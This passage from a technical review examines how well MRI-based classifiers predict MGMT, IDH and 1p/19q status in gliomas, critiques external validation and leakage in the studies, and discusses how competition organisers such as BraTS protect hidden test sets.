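I² is the share of the variation between results that chance cannot explain. Here it is 94%, so the studies disagree too much for 0.78 to describe a typical classifier. The stricter studies agree with one another and their interval excludes 0.5, which is the best evidence that radiomics can detect something about MGMT methylation.

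Doniselli and colleagues use "external validation" loosely. Thirteen of the 26 studies tested a finished model on separate patients, but in seven of those 13, the patients came from the same institution as the training patients.

The restriction to grade IV tumours also matters. Doniselli and colleagues suggest that models do better on mixed grades because methylation differs between lower-grade and higher-grade gliomas. Restricting the grade reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because they used the 2016 classification, under which a grade IV glioblastoma could still have an IDH mutation. The 0.65 applies to studies that used outside testing and included only grade IV tumours, so we cannot tell how much of the fall from 0.78 came from each condition.

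Some individual results are higher. The review's table lists an AUC of 0.88 for a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, validated on 60 glioblastoma patients from another institution. Chance would not explain an AUC that high in a single test. But two other glioblastoma studies, with 43 and 49 outside patients, have AUCs of 0.63 and 0.67. The results in the meta-analysis's stricter group agree with each other so closely that the group probably excludes Li's result, perhaps because the paper gave no measure of uncertainty. Testing Li's model, unchanged, on the Seoul or Toulouse patients would be more useful than training another model on BraTS.

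At least one high result in the review looks doubtful. Do and colleagues (2022) reported an accuracy of almost 93% in 53 patients. Robinet and colleagues tried to repeat the work with the published settings, but their results were close to chance. They matched the reported results only when they selected the features before splitting the data, and they infer that Do and colleagues may have done the same. The review lists an AUC of 0.87 for this study, and Do and colleagues supplied missing data for the pooled estimate, so the pooled figure of 0.78 may include a score inflated by leakage.

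Chen and colleagues' AUC of 0.624 on 81 patients who were not in BraTS is also consistent with a weak signal, but its interval reaches down to about 0.50. The same team found that a small network with two hidden layers had an AUC of 0.618 in cross-validation, close to the 0.63 of much larger networks. If there were a complex pattern that only a powerful network could learn, the larger networks should have scored clearly higher.

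### No signal, or a weak one

Kim and colleagues conclude that conventional MRI cannot predict methylation, but they write in their limitations that they "cannot conclude that MGMT prediction is 'impossible'". The more cautious statement is right, because their results and those of most other careful tests could mean either that the four standard sequences contain no trace of methylation or that they contain a faint one that noisy labels and small datasets obscure.

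The AUC is only about 0.6 even in cross-validation, where the training and test patients come from the same hospitals, so differences between hospitals are not the main problem.

Errors in the test labels can lower the measured AUC only a little. If laboratory errors affected 10% of the labels in each class, the winner's 0.62 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.65, and if they affected 16%, to 0.68. The same corrections would raise its result in Seoul from 0.56 to between 0.58 and 0.59. These figures do not account for errors in the training labels, which may also have weakened the program.

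The number of patients is harder to dismiss, because it limits both training and testing. A test needs about 260 patients, half of them methylated, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true AUC of 0.60 from guessing, and about 1,050 for a true AUC of 0.55. Neither Toulouse nor Seoul had enough patients to rule out a signal that weak, and even Seoul's 304 glioblastomas would be too few.

A learning curve would show whether more training patients would help. A researcher would train the same network on 100, 200, 400 and 800 patients and test each version on the same outside group. If the AUC rose steadily, a larger dataset might eventually produce a useful classifier, but if it stayed flat, the images would more likely be the limit. Kim and colleagues merged the two datasets, for a total of 985 patients, and found no significant gain over training on either one alone, but they did not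 publish a full curve.

Even a classifier that matched the optimistic estimates would be of little clinical use. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.65, with scores that follow a bell curve in each class, and half the patients have methylated tumours. A hospital might set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly calls only 10% of methylated tumours unmethylated. It would then recognise 23% of the unmethylated tumours. Of the patients it called unmethylated, about 30% would have a methylated tumour and could lose a treatment likely to help them.

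These findings don't apply to other kinds of MRI. Kim and colleagues propose adding diffusion imaging, which reflects how densely cells are packed, and perfusion imaging, which measures blood flow. Doniselli and colleagues list a study that used both in 381 glioblastomas, with an AUC of 0.70, and one that used perfusion alone in 59 patients, with an AUC of 0.84. Neither study used a separate validation set. Researchers cannot test the idea on the BraTS data, which contain only the four standard sequences.

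## Predicting IDH mutation and 1p/19q codeletion: results that held on outside patients

Several IDH classifiers have worked well at hospitals that supplied no training data, even though researchers train these classifiers on many of the heavily reused public glioma scans. Heavy reuse alone is therefore not enough to make a classifier fail elsewhere. Scores on the reused patients may still be inflated, but the scans evidently contain enough information for a program to learn to predict at least one marker.

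### A test on more than 1,100 patients

The largest of these tests comes from the UT Southwestern group, which retracted its first IDH paper over a coding error. In their 2023 study, Bangalore Yogananda and colleagues trained two versions of nnU-Net, one on T2 images alone and one on all four sequences. Each network labels every tumour voxel as IDH-mutant or not, and the patient's result is the label given to the majority of voxels.

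They trained two versions of each network, one on 227 patients from TCIA and the other on 683 patients from TCIA and the Erasmus Glioma Database (EGD), a public collection from Rotterdam. They tested both versions on patients from UT Southwestern, New York University, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the UCSF collection. They also tested the TCIA-only version on EGD.

| Network | Training patients | Test patients | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no mutation" | AUC |
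|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 only | 227 | 1,622 | 85.4% | 75.4% | 0.87 |
| T2 only | 683 | 1,166 | 87.6% | 78.6% | 0.89 |
| Four sequences | 227 | 1,622 | 91.0% | 75.4% | 0.94 |
| Four sequences | 683 | 1,166 | 92.8% | 78.6% | 0.96 |

The AUC of 0.96 has a margin of error of about 0.02, based on 1,166 tumours, 249 of them mutated. The team compared only four combinations of network and training data, so choosing the best one cannot have raised the AUC much. Adding EGD to the training data improved both networks' accuracy at all four remaining centres.

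The results are less even within centres. In Wisconsin, only 19 of 175 tumours had a mutation, so always answering "no mutation" would be right for 89% of patients. The T2 network trained on 227 patients was right for 85%, although it found 15 of the 19 mutated tumours. At UT Southwestern, the four-sequence network was right for 95.3% of patients scanned on the hospital's machines but only 87.7% of those referred with outside scans. Older or different scanners may explain the gap, but referred patients may also have had different tumours.

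UCSF supplied 299 patients to BraTS 2021, but this study trained on the TCGA and IvyGAP collections, so that overlap does not affect it. Bangalore Yogananda and colleagues do not describe checking for patients shared between their training and test sets. TCGA collected tumours from many hospitals, so a few of its patients could also be in a test set. They would make little difference to the results. If 50 of the 1,166 test patients had also been in training, and the network had classified all 50 correctly, its accuracy on the others would still be 92.5%. The paper lists its training patients by identifier, so the test hospitals could check whether any of their patients were among them.

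### A second network and its rivals

Chakrabarty, LaMontagne and colleagues (2023), in *MRI-based classification of IDH mutation and 1p/19q codeletion status of gliomas*, trained a "2.5D" program, which combines three networks that each read the scan slice by slice in a different plane. To predict IDH mutation, they trained it on the images and ages of 223 patients from BraTS and IvyGAP. To predict 1p/19q codeletion, they trained it on the images and tumour locations of 348 patients.

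| Test patients | IDH: patients | IDH: AUC (95% interval) | 1p/19q: patients | 1p/19q: AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 62 | 0.925 (0.81 to 1.00) | 118 | 0.782 (0.63 to 0.92) |
| Washington University | 337 | 0.874 (0.83 to 0.92) | 189 | 0.754 (0.67 to 0.84) |
| EGD | 425 | 0.933 (0.90 to 0.96) | 259 | 0.842 (0.78 to 0.90) |

The paper claims external validation on 968 patients from 11 centres, but this total includes the TCGA patients, whom the paper treats as an internal test set. Only Washington University and Rotterdam are outside centres.

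Chakrabarty and colleagues removed patients who appeared in both TCGA and BraTS. They do not mention checking for overlap between BraTS and their own hospital, Washington University. That check would be worth making because some hospitals sent scans to BraTS directly. Shared patients are unlikely to explain the good IDH results, because the program did better on the Rotterdam patients.

They also ran other teams' published IDH models on the Washington University patients. One, by Choi and colleagues, was trained in Seoul and had already been tested externally several times. *External Validation of a Convolutional Neural Network for IDH Mutation Prediction* (Hrapșa, Florian and colleagues, 2022) lists the original results and adds new ones from Cluj-Napoca, Romania.

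| Where Choi's model was tested | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A second hospital in Seoul | 107 | 0.94 |
| TCIA | 203 | 0.86 |
| Cluj-Napoca | 21 | 0.74 |
| Washington University | Up to 337 | 0.705 |

The Romanian result has an interval of 0.53 to 0.91, which is too wide to show much by itself. The Washington University interval is 0.64 to 0.77, which excludes the original scores of 0.94 and 0.86. The patients and scanners differed, but different people also ran the program, and a small mistake in preparing the images could lower the AUC.

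The second model, by van der Voort and colleagues, has an AUC of 0.592 in the results table. In the text, the 2.5D program is only 0.113 ahead of it, which would make the second model's AUC about 0.76, so one of these figures must be wrong.

The drop in performance at UCSF is also smaller than the reported AUCs suggest. *Radiomics-based models to predict IDH mutation status and prognosis in gliomas* reports that the best AUC fell from 0.90 in Istanbul to 0.68 at UCSF. But for all three models tested at UCSF, the AUC equals the accuracy to two decimal places. This can happen when the classes are balanced and the AUC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions, which discards the ranking of patients that an AUC should measure. Accuracy is the fairer comparison, and it fell from 0.80 to 0.68. The study also selected UCSF patients without a mutation to match the younger ages in Istanbul, which made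 age less useful for prediction.

By contrast, *IDH Mutation Assessment in Gliomas from Anatomical MRI Using Deep Learning* (Bas and Ozturk-Isik, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.971 at UCSF. Bas and Ozturk-Isik trained and tested their program on patients from that one collection, with 59 in the test set, so the result cannot show how well it would work elsewhere.

### The pooled results

*Diagnostic performance of deep learning for predicting glioma isocitrate dehydrogenase*, the 2025 meta-analysis, combines test results for both markers:

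| Marker | Studies | Patients | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 52 | 8,243 | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.87) |
| 1p/19q codeletion | 15 | 1,615 | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.82) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.88) |

Sensitivity is the share of mutated tumours that a program correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of unmutated tumours that it correctly identifies. If 20 of 100 patients had an IDH mutation, a program with the pooled sensitivity and specificity would find 16 of them and wrongly flag 12 of the other 80.

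These averages are probably too high for a new hospital. The meta-analysis used results from outside patients when a study had them, and otherwise from held-out patients in the original data. Only 37 of the 104 reviewed studies tested on outside patients. The meta-analysis also took the best model from each paper and found signs that weak IDH results had gone unpublished. Its predicted ranges for a new IDH study are wide, from 0.62 to 0.92 for sensitivity and from 0.55 to 0.96 for specificity.

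One entry in its list of studies gives an outdated AUC of 0.95 for the UT Southwestern group's 1p/19q network. The group had corrected that figure to 0.78 two years earlier.

### How much of the 1p/19q score comes from IDH

A tumour with a true 1p/19q codeletion almost always has an IDH mutation as well. A program can therefore rule out codeletion in many patients just by recognising tumours without an IDH mutation, most of which are glioblastomas. Telling oligodendroglioma from astrocytoma is harder, since both have the mutation.

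Of the 189 Washington University tumours, 65 had the codeletion and 72 were grade 4, the most aggressive grade. Five were recorded as both. If the grade 4 tumours were exactly the ones without an IDH mutation, a program that identified IDH status perfectly but could not detect the codeletion itself would have an AUC of 0.73 for predicting codeletion, close to the 0.754 that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Their program does not identify IDH status perfectly, so it probably detects some sign of the codeletion too. An AUC for the IDH-mutant tumours alone would measure how well it does this.

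Those five tumours may also have been wrongly labelled as codeleted. They were glioblastomas without an IDH mutation, and the patients survived a median of 5.2 months, which does not fit an oligodendroglioma. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that the usual fluorescent-probe test can mistake a partial loss of a chromosome arm for a complete one. The program classified all five as "not codeleted". If that was correct, its sensitivity at this hospital was 80% instead of 74%.

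They make a similar but weaker argument about IDH. Among patients whose predicted IDH status differed from the laboratory result, those predicted to have a mutation lived for a median of 47.6 months, against 16.9 months for the others. But the program uses age, and younger patients tend to live longer whatever their IDH status, so the difference could arise even if every laboratory result were correct.

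### One team, both markers

Results for IDH and MGMT prediction are hard to compare across studies because the patients and methods differ. Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues trained classifiers for both markers on the UCSF and UPenn collections, then tested them on patients from the University of Missouri (*Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction*, 2026).

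| Marker | Validation AUC | Test AUC | Missouri AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.82) |
| MGMT methylation | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.57 (0.52 to 0.63) |

MGMT's AUC fell more than IDH's when measured from the validation score (0.24 against 0.17), but less when measured from the test score (0.11 against 0.17). The test score is the better baseline because the team tried 500 configurations for each marker and combined some of those that did best in validation. On the 31 MGMT validation patients, the best of 500 independent useless models would score about 0.82, so a validation AUC of 0.81 is hardly evidence of a signal. The test sets had only about 30 patients each, so the study cannot establish which marker's AUC fell more, but it does show that IDH remained much easier to predict in Missouri.

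The drop has several possible causes. All the training scans were taken before surgery, while all the Missouri scans were taken after it, and most of the Missouri patients had also had radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Surgery leaves cavities and blood, and radiation can cause swelling that resembles tumour. The hospital and scanners also differed.

Treatment might also alter the marker itself. An IDH mutation normally persists, but Christodoulou and colleagues cite a small series in which MGMT status changed in 5 of 13 treated patients. In a study of 418 pairs of samples, MGMT status changed in only 7%. If 7% of the labels in each class were wrong, an AUC of 0.68 would fall to about 0.65, so changes on that scale cannot explain an AUC of 0.57.

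They call 0.77 a lower bound on how well the IDH model would do before surgery. That is plausible but unproven, because treatment can also leave clues to the tumour type. A test on untreated patients from another hospital would settle it.

The IDH model's cut-off also failed to transfer. In Missouri, the model found 86 of the 96 mutated tumours but wrongly flagged 299 of the 462 others. Its accuracy was 45%, while always answering "no mutation" would have given 83%. A hospital would have to reset the cut-off on its own patients before using such a model.

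The Missouri patients come from a different hospital than the training patients, and nothing suggests an overlap. In the training data, the paper counts 112 IDH-mutant tumours among 226 UPenn patients, although UPenn-GBM is a glioblastoma collection and only 6 of the 65 UPenn patients with known IDH status in the MGMT data had a mutation. Wrong labels or repeated cases could explain the high count, and either would make the internal AUC of 0.94 unreliable.

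### Why IDH is easier to predict

IDH-mutant gliomas differ from other gliomas in ways a doctor can see without a computer. The patients are younger, and the tumours enhance little or not at all and have clearer edges. Tumours without the mutation often have a thick, irregular enhancing rim. In *Beyond Imaging and Genetic Signature in Glioblastoma*, a study of 120 high-grade gliomas, age and a frontal or temporal location were among the strongest predictors.

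Some IDH-mutant astrocytomas look bright on T2 but mostly dark on FLAIR, a pattern called the T2-FLAIR mismatch. *T2-FLAIR digital subtraction radiomics versus neuroradiologist visual assessment for differentiating IDH-mutant astrocytomas* included a test on outside patients, all with non-enhancing low-grade gliomas. In that test, neuroradiologists saw the mismatch in 9 of the 22 IDH-mutant astrocytomas and in none of the 16 other tumours. Researchers have found no comparably reliable sign of MGMT methylation.

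Because these differences are visible, an IDH classifier should be judged by how much it improves on a doctor's prediction from the patient's age and a quick look at the scan, not only by whether its AUC exceeds 0.5.

### What a simple model can do

Age alone predicted IDH mutation with an AUC of 0.786 on the test patients in *Isocitrate dehydrogenase (IDH) status prediction in histopathology images of gliomas*, but only 0.689 in *Predicting prognosis and IDH mutation status for patients with lower-grade gliomas*. Leaving out glioblastomas removes many of the older patients without a mutation, so the AUC for age alone depends on which tumours a study includes.

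Radiologists can score visible features with a standard list called VASARI. In lower-grade gliomas, the degree of enhancement alone predicted IDH1 genotype with an AUC of 0.779 (*Qualitative and Quantitative MRI Analysis in IDH1 Genotype Prediction of Lower-Grade Gliomas*). *VASARI 2.0* reports an AUC of about 0.9 for the same feature and for the proportion of the tumour that does not enhance. *Beyond invasive biopsies* combined 12 features and reached 0.930, or 0.933 with age added, but it did not test the model on outside patients.

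In *Explainable volumetric deep learning from contrast-enhanced T1-weighted MRI for preoperative IDH prediction*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an image network with a baseline model using age and VASARI features on 138 patients at a second hospital. The network had an AUC of 0.929, and the baseline had 0.782.

The baseline should have been stronger. At the second hospital, patients without a mutation had an average age of 58.3 years (standard deviation 9.8), and those with one averaged 43.4 (standard deviation 10.1). If age follows a bell curve in each group, the AUC of age alone is:

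AUC = Φ[(58.3 − 43.4) / √(9.8² + 10.1²)] ≈ 0.85

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Age alone would therefore have beaten the model that combined age with visible features, probably because the weights learned at the first hospital did not suit the second. Compared with age alone, the network's advantage shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.08.

Even 0.08 may be too favourable an estimate, because Zheng and colleagues tried six classifiers for each type of network and reported the one with the highest AUC on the outside patients. The same model had an AUC of only 0.795 (interval 0.67 to 0.92) on 65 held-out patients from the first hospital.

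The four-sequence network from UT Southwestern, which reached an AUC of 0.96, is the stronger evidence that scans add predictive information beyond the patient's age. The network was not given age, but it might have estimated it from brain shrinkage. For comparison, its developers could report the AUC for age alone, and for age combined with contrast enhancement, on the same 1,166 patients.

A baseline or classifier intended for use before surgery cannot use the tumour's grade, because pathologists determine it from tissue. Under the current classification, grade is also almost a proxy for IDH mutation status. In Zheng and colleagues' data, all 243 tumours without a mutation were grade 4, compared with 31 of the 219 with one. At the second hospital, classifying every grade 4 tumour as unmutated and every other tumour as mutated would give an AUC of 0.95, higher than the image network's.

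*A Tumour-Aware Multimodal Framework for Explainable Prediction of IDH Mutation in Gliomas* (Al-Quraishi, Zaboon and colleagues, 2026) used 622 BraTS 2021 patients and did not test its models on outside patients. The best model combined the scans with clinical information, and the paper lists tumour grade, age and sex as clinical variables. If the model received the grade, its score cannot show what the scans reveal about IDH, and the model would need to be run again without grade to find out.

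## What organisers can do to keep a shared test informative

The strongest IDH results came from patients whose data had not been used in development. Competition organisers can give every team this kind of test by withholding some cases, but each score they publish reveals a little about those cases. The next table lists the main ways to limit this and shows whether the BraTS glioma task uses them.

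| Measure | What it mainly prevents | Main cost | Use in BraTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding labels | Training on the answers | Organisers have to score every entry | Validation and test cases |
| Limiting submissions | Tuning many versions on the scores | Slower feedback | Two entries in the final test, many on the leaderboard |
| Running programs in containers | Access to the test scans | Computing and technical support | Final test, since 2021 |
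| Ladder or reusable holdout | Learning from chance differences in scores | Less feedback, and a need for many cases | No sign of either |
| Adding test cases | Reliance on cases that teams have used for years | Expert annotation, and scores that differ between years | Several editions |
| Testing inside hospitals | Results that hold only where hospitals share scans | Weeks of set-up | Only in the related FeTS challenge |

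### Withheld labels and submission limits

Participants can recover withheld labels if they are allowed enough submissions. Suppose a leaderboard shows accuracy on 87 patients. A participant submits a list of predictions, changes the prediction for one patient and submits the list again. If the accuracy rises, the new prediction is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. Repeating this for every patient reveals all 87 labels in 88 submissions.

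Limiting the number of submissions makes it much harder for teams to tune their models to the test data. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models* describes a competition on joint damage in rheumatoid arthritis in which each team could submit three times a week for nine weeks, then twice in the final round. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* reports a stricter limit of five submissions in total. But the organisers ran all five on the test data and used each team's best model as its final entry, and picking the best of even five attempts can inflate a score.

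Limits on each team's submissions also don't cap the number of teams. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* reports that 1,010 teams submitted 34,262 versions of their programs, or about 34 each, to a competition on grading prostate cancer. The organisers returned scores only on a tuning set and kept data from separate internal and external patients for blind validation.

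BraTS has a similar design. In their proposal for the 2025 edition, the organisers allow multiple submissions on the validation cases but only two in the final test. This limit does not apply to the leaderboard. If the organisers counted the better of two equally good programs in the final test, chance would inflate its average Dice score by only about 0.002 on 800 cases, assuming the two programs' scores differ on individual patients as much as those of RC-aware nnU-Net and an ordinary nnU-Net did.

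### Running the program instead of collecting predictions

For the final test, BraTS teams submit their programs as containers, which package each program with all the software it needs to run on the organisers' computers. Teams then cannot correct an outline by hand or adapt a program to the look of the test images.

BraTS still gives participants the validation scans and then scores the predictions they upload. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* describes a stricter arrangement, used in a competition on COVID severity in chest X-rays. Participants submitted their programs in containers in both the validation and test phases, after practising on 12 separate cases. If BraTS did the same, teams could no longer look at the validation scans on which their programs failed, and the organisers would have to pay for many more runs.

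Containers do not protect against people who hold the labels. Under the BraTS proposal, the organisers, the clinical evaluators and Sage Bionetworks, which runs the competition's online platform, have access to the validation and test labels. Members of the organisers' groups may enter, but they cannot win or appear in the official ranking.

Containers also let organisers run an old program on new patients' scans. Teams in the 2025 final test had to agree that the organisers could publish their containers. If the organisers publish them, any hospital with suitable scans and hardware can test a winning program itself.

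### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed *The Ladder* for leaderboards that many people use repeatedly. It shows a team a new score only if the score beats the team's previous best by a set margin:

1. The organisers choose a margin and store the best score they have shown the team so far.
2. The team submits a program, and the software calculates its score on the hidden labels.
3. If this score beats the stored one by more than the margin, the team sees it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. It becomes the new stored score.
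4. Otherwise, the team sees the old stored score again.

Here is a hypothetical example with accuracy on 100 patients and a margin of 0.05.

| Submission | Actual accuracy | Accuracy it has to exceed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | – | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the team that its second program got four more patients right than its third. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a team that based its next program on it would start fitting its programs to these particular patients.

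A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates one for each submission. The margin is s/√n, where n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference in score between the new program and the previous best. If two classifiers disagree on 20 of 100 patients, for example, the margin is about 0.045. If the new classifier is right on 13 of the 20, its accuracy is 0.06 higher and the team sees the new score. If it is right on 12, the gain is 0.04 and the team sees the previous best score.

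They tested this version with an attack in which a team submits random guesses and combines those that happen to score well. With 4,000 hidden labels, the attack inflated the score strongly on an ordinary leaderboard but only slightly on the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking barely changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder did little harm, but not that it prevents overfitting.

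In theory, after k submissions to a test set of n cases, the error in the displayed score grows no faster than roughly (log k / n)^(1/3). Extra submissions therefore add little error, but adding cases reduces it slowly. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, proves that the number of cases needed grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds randomness to the algorithm and reduces the error to the order of 1/n^0.4, so halving it takes between five and six times as many cases. For a single program, fixed in advance and tested once, halving the error takes four times as many.

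These guarantees are too weak to be useful for a test set as small as BraTS's. Ignoring constant factors, the error bound for 1,000 submissions on 219 validation cases is (6.9/219)^(1/3), or 0.32. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 55,000 cases. This is a worst-case bound, and the Ladder could do much better with ordinary participants, but the theory does not guarantee that.

### The reusable holdout

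Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, consider a researcher who can freely explore the training data but can use the holdout cases only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. It works as follows:

1. The researcher asks about a classifier, and the algorithm calculates its accuracy on both the training and the holdout cases.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, the researcher receives the training accuracy. This reveals only that the two figures are close.
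3. If they differ by more, the researcher receives the holdout accuracy with fresh noise added, and the algorithm takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the algorithm stops answering.

In this hypothetical example, the threshold is 0.04 and the budget starts at three.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
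| A | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.62 | 3 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.030 | 0.60 | 2 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.055 | 0.66 | 2 |

The answer shows that classifier B has memorised its training cases. The answer for C is 0.05 too high because it reveals so little. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. It limits each patient's influence on an answer, so the researcher cannot gradually work out which patients a classifier got right.

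Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on simulated data with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 random features unrelated to the labels. The simulated researcher kept features that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stayed close to the true value. When they made 20 features weakly informative, the researcher still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

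The number of cases is again the difficulty. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for how many holdout cases are enough to guarantee a given precision. For 100 questions, a budget of 10 and answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 14 million patients. A single test of one classifier needs about 100 for the same precision. The proof uses very conservative constants, and the method worked in the simulation with far fewer cases. But the simulation still used 10,000 holdout cases, nearly five times the number in all of BraTS 2021.

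Another problem is that neural networks often get almost every training case right. The gap between training and test accuracy would then exceed the threshold on nearly every question, using up budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate need not come from the training set. A team could submit its cross-validated accuracy instead, and the algorithm would either confirm or correct it.

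The same paper describes a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of yeses. It could suit a small molecular test set. Suppose organisers with 116 patients answer up to 100 questions of the form "Is this classifier's AUC above 0.68?" and stop at the first yes. A useless classifier has about a 0.05% chance of passing, so the chance that any of 100 useless ones passes is at most about 5%. Until the first yes, the researcher receives only noes and can learn little from them. The drawback is that a classifier with a true AUC of 0.65 would fail about 70% of the time.

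### Adoption in medical competitions

One biomedical competition adopted a variant of the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) warns that the Ladder can fail on small samples and proposes a variant called LadderBoot. When a submission beats the previous best, the team sees a score calculated on a random resample of the cases, which hides the exact score. LadderBoot also works with any measure, whereas the Ladder needs one that averages over cases, which rules out the AUC.

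*Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* reports on a competition to predict how strongly drug-like compounds bind to kinases, a family of enzymes. The competition used a modified LadderBoot in one round and allowed one submission a day for 60 days. It ran on the same online platform as BraTS, so the software would not be entirely new to BraTS's hosts. No medical imaging competition appears to have used the Ladder or the reusable holdout.

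Other organisers have added noise more simply. A leukaemia competition had only 100 test patients and used them for both weekly feedback and the final ranking. According to *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*, the organisers scored each week's entries on a different random subset of about 75 patients. This makes individual labels harder to work out, but any two subsets share about 56 patients, so a team that kept whatever scored well over 12 weeks would still be adapting to the final test.

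### New test cases and old scores

The surest way to refresh a test is to add patients whose scans no program has processed. For the 2025 glioma task, the BraTS organisers planned 2,800 training cases, 400 validation cases and 800 test cases. Parts of the test set came from earlier editions but had never been public, and the organisers added new cases. They justify the 70:10:20 split as standard practice in machine learning, but do not say how small a difference between programs the test should detect.

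New cases take a lot of expert time, since the proposal requires at least two experienced neuroradiologists to approve each reference mask. They also make total scores no longer comparable with those from earlier years. Suppose last year's winner scored 0.85, and this year's scores 0.83 on a test set that is half old cases and half new. If this year's winner scored 0.87 on the old cases and 0.79 on the new ones, it did better than last year's on the same patients, and its total is lower because the new cases are harder. Organisers can make this clear by publishing separate scores for the old and new cases.

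Organisers can also run earlier programs on the new test set, but only if they kept the containers. In the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, Zenk and colleagues received five new programs and compared them with 36 that teams had submitted to BraTS 2021. The best new program came seventh, behind six from the previous year. Without the older programs in the comparison, it would have ranked first, and its developers could have presented it as the state of the art.

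In the 2025 proposal, the organisers also planned to check the reference masks by having several specialists independently outline some of the test cases, so that they could compare the programs' scores with how closely the specialists agreed. If two specialists reach a Dice score of only 0.85 with each other, a program's rise from 0.90 to 0.91 against one specialist's mask may have no medical meaning.

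### Sending programs to hospitals

In FeTS, Zenk and colleagues sent the programs to hospitals, which ran them on their own patients' scans and returned only the scores, so the scans stayed where they were. The test included 32 institutions on six continents. Its test set was more than four times as large as that of BraTS 2021, which would mean over 2,280 patients if the comparison is with that year's 570 test cases.

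The best program's median Dice score, averaged over the three tumour regions, was above 0.9 at most hospitals. At several others, scores were clearly lower, mostly for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. The leading programs scored about the same within each hospital, but scores varied much more between hospitals. A hospital's patients and scanners may therefore affect its results more than which of the leading programs it picks.

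The top program failed on some patients at hospitals that had supplied training cases as well as at hospitals that had not. It sometimes marked bright areas from another disease as swelling, or missed a small enhancing spot away from the main tumour. An average over all patients would not show these failures.

Setting up the software took several weeks, and the organisers had to solve problems remotely from log files, emails and video calls. Five institutions could run only some of the programs. Several reported that the converted BraTS containers did not work with their graphics processors, whereas containers built on the organisers' recommended base ran everywhere. The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking because too many of their results were missing. Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 programs on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or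 about 75 seconds per program for each patient.

The organisers also had less control over the reference masks. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share cases from 1,201 patients. One organiser inspected them and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty masks, duplicate scans and badly aligned images. The organisers could not inspect the cases that were not shared. Removing the 125 faulty cases did not change the results significantly, perhaps because the training data contain similar errors.

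Zenk and colleagues suggest finding bad masks more quickly by first checking the cases where a segmentation program scores lowest. When they sorted the cases by the 2021 winner's Dice score, the lowest fifth contained 54.4% of the major errors. But organisers who correct only those masks would favour the program they used for sorting, because they would remove errors that lowered its score and leave those that raised it. Sorting by the average score of several programs would reduce this bias.

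Such a network of hospitals is hard to maintain for years because staff, hardware and software change. Zenk and colleagues propose using it as a second phase, after an ordinary competition has selected promising programs. That would limit the work for hospitals and still show where a program fails.

### Correcting a test set after release

Organisers can also find errors in their own data split. PANORAMA, a competition on detecting pancreatic cancer in CT scans, has 2,238 public training cases and a hidden tuning set of 100 cases for its development leaderboard. In January 2025, Natalia Alves announced in *Re-evaluation of the Development Phase* that 14 of the tuning cases were also in the training set. The organisers removed them from the tuning set and recalculated every team's results on the remaining 86.

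The changes were small. All the new scores lay within the 95% confidence intervals of the old ones, and each team's own submissions stayed in the same order. The organisers concluded that the error had not affected which model a team would choose for the final test, which used different cases.

The unchanged order is the more convincing evidence, because confidence intervals on 100 cases are wide enough to hide a real leak. Suppose a program is right on 80% of new cases but has memorised all 14 shared ones. It would score 82.8% on the full set, and that 2.8-point increase is well within the margin of about eight percentage points. The announcement also does not report whether the order of the teams changed.

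PANORAMA's response is still a good example to follow, since the organisers reported the number of shared cases, recalculated the old results and explained what the error could have affected. The same mistake could happen in BraTS, because some of its patients have more than one case.

### The unprotected training cases

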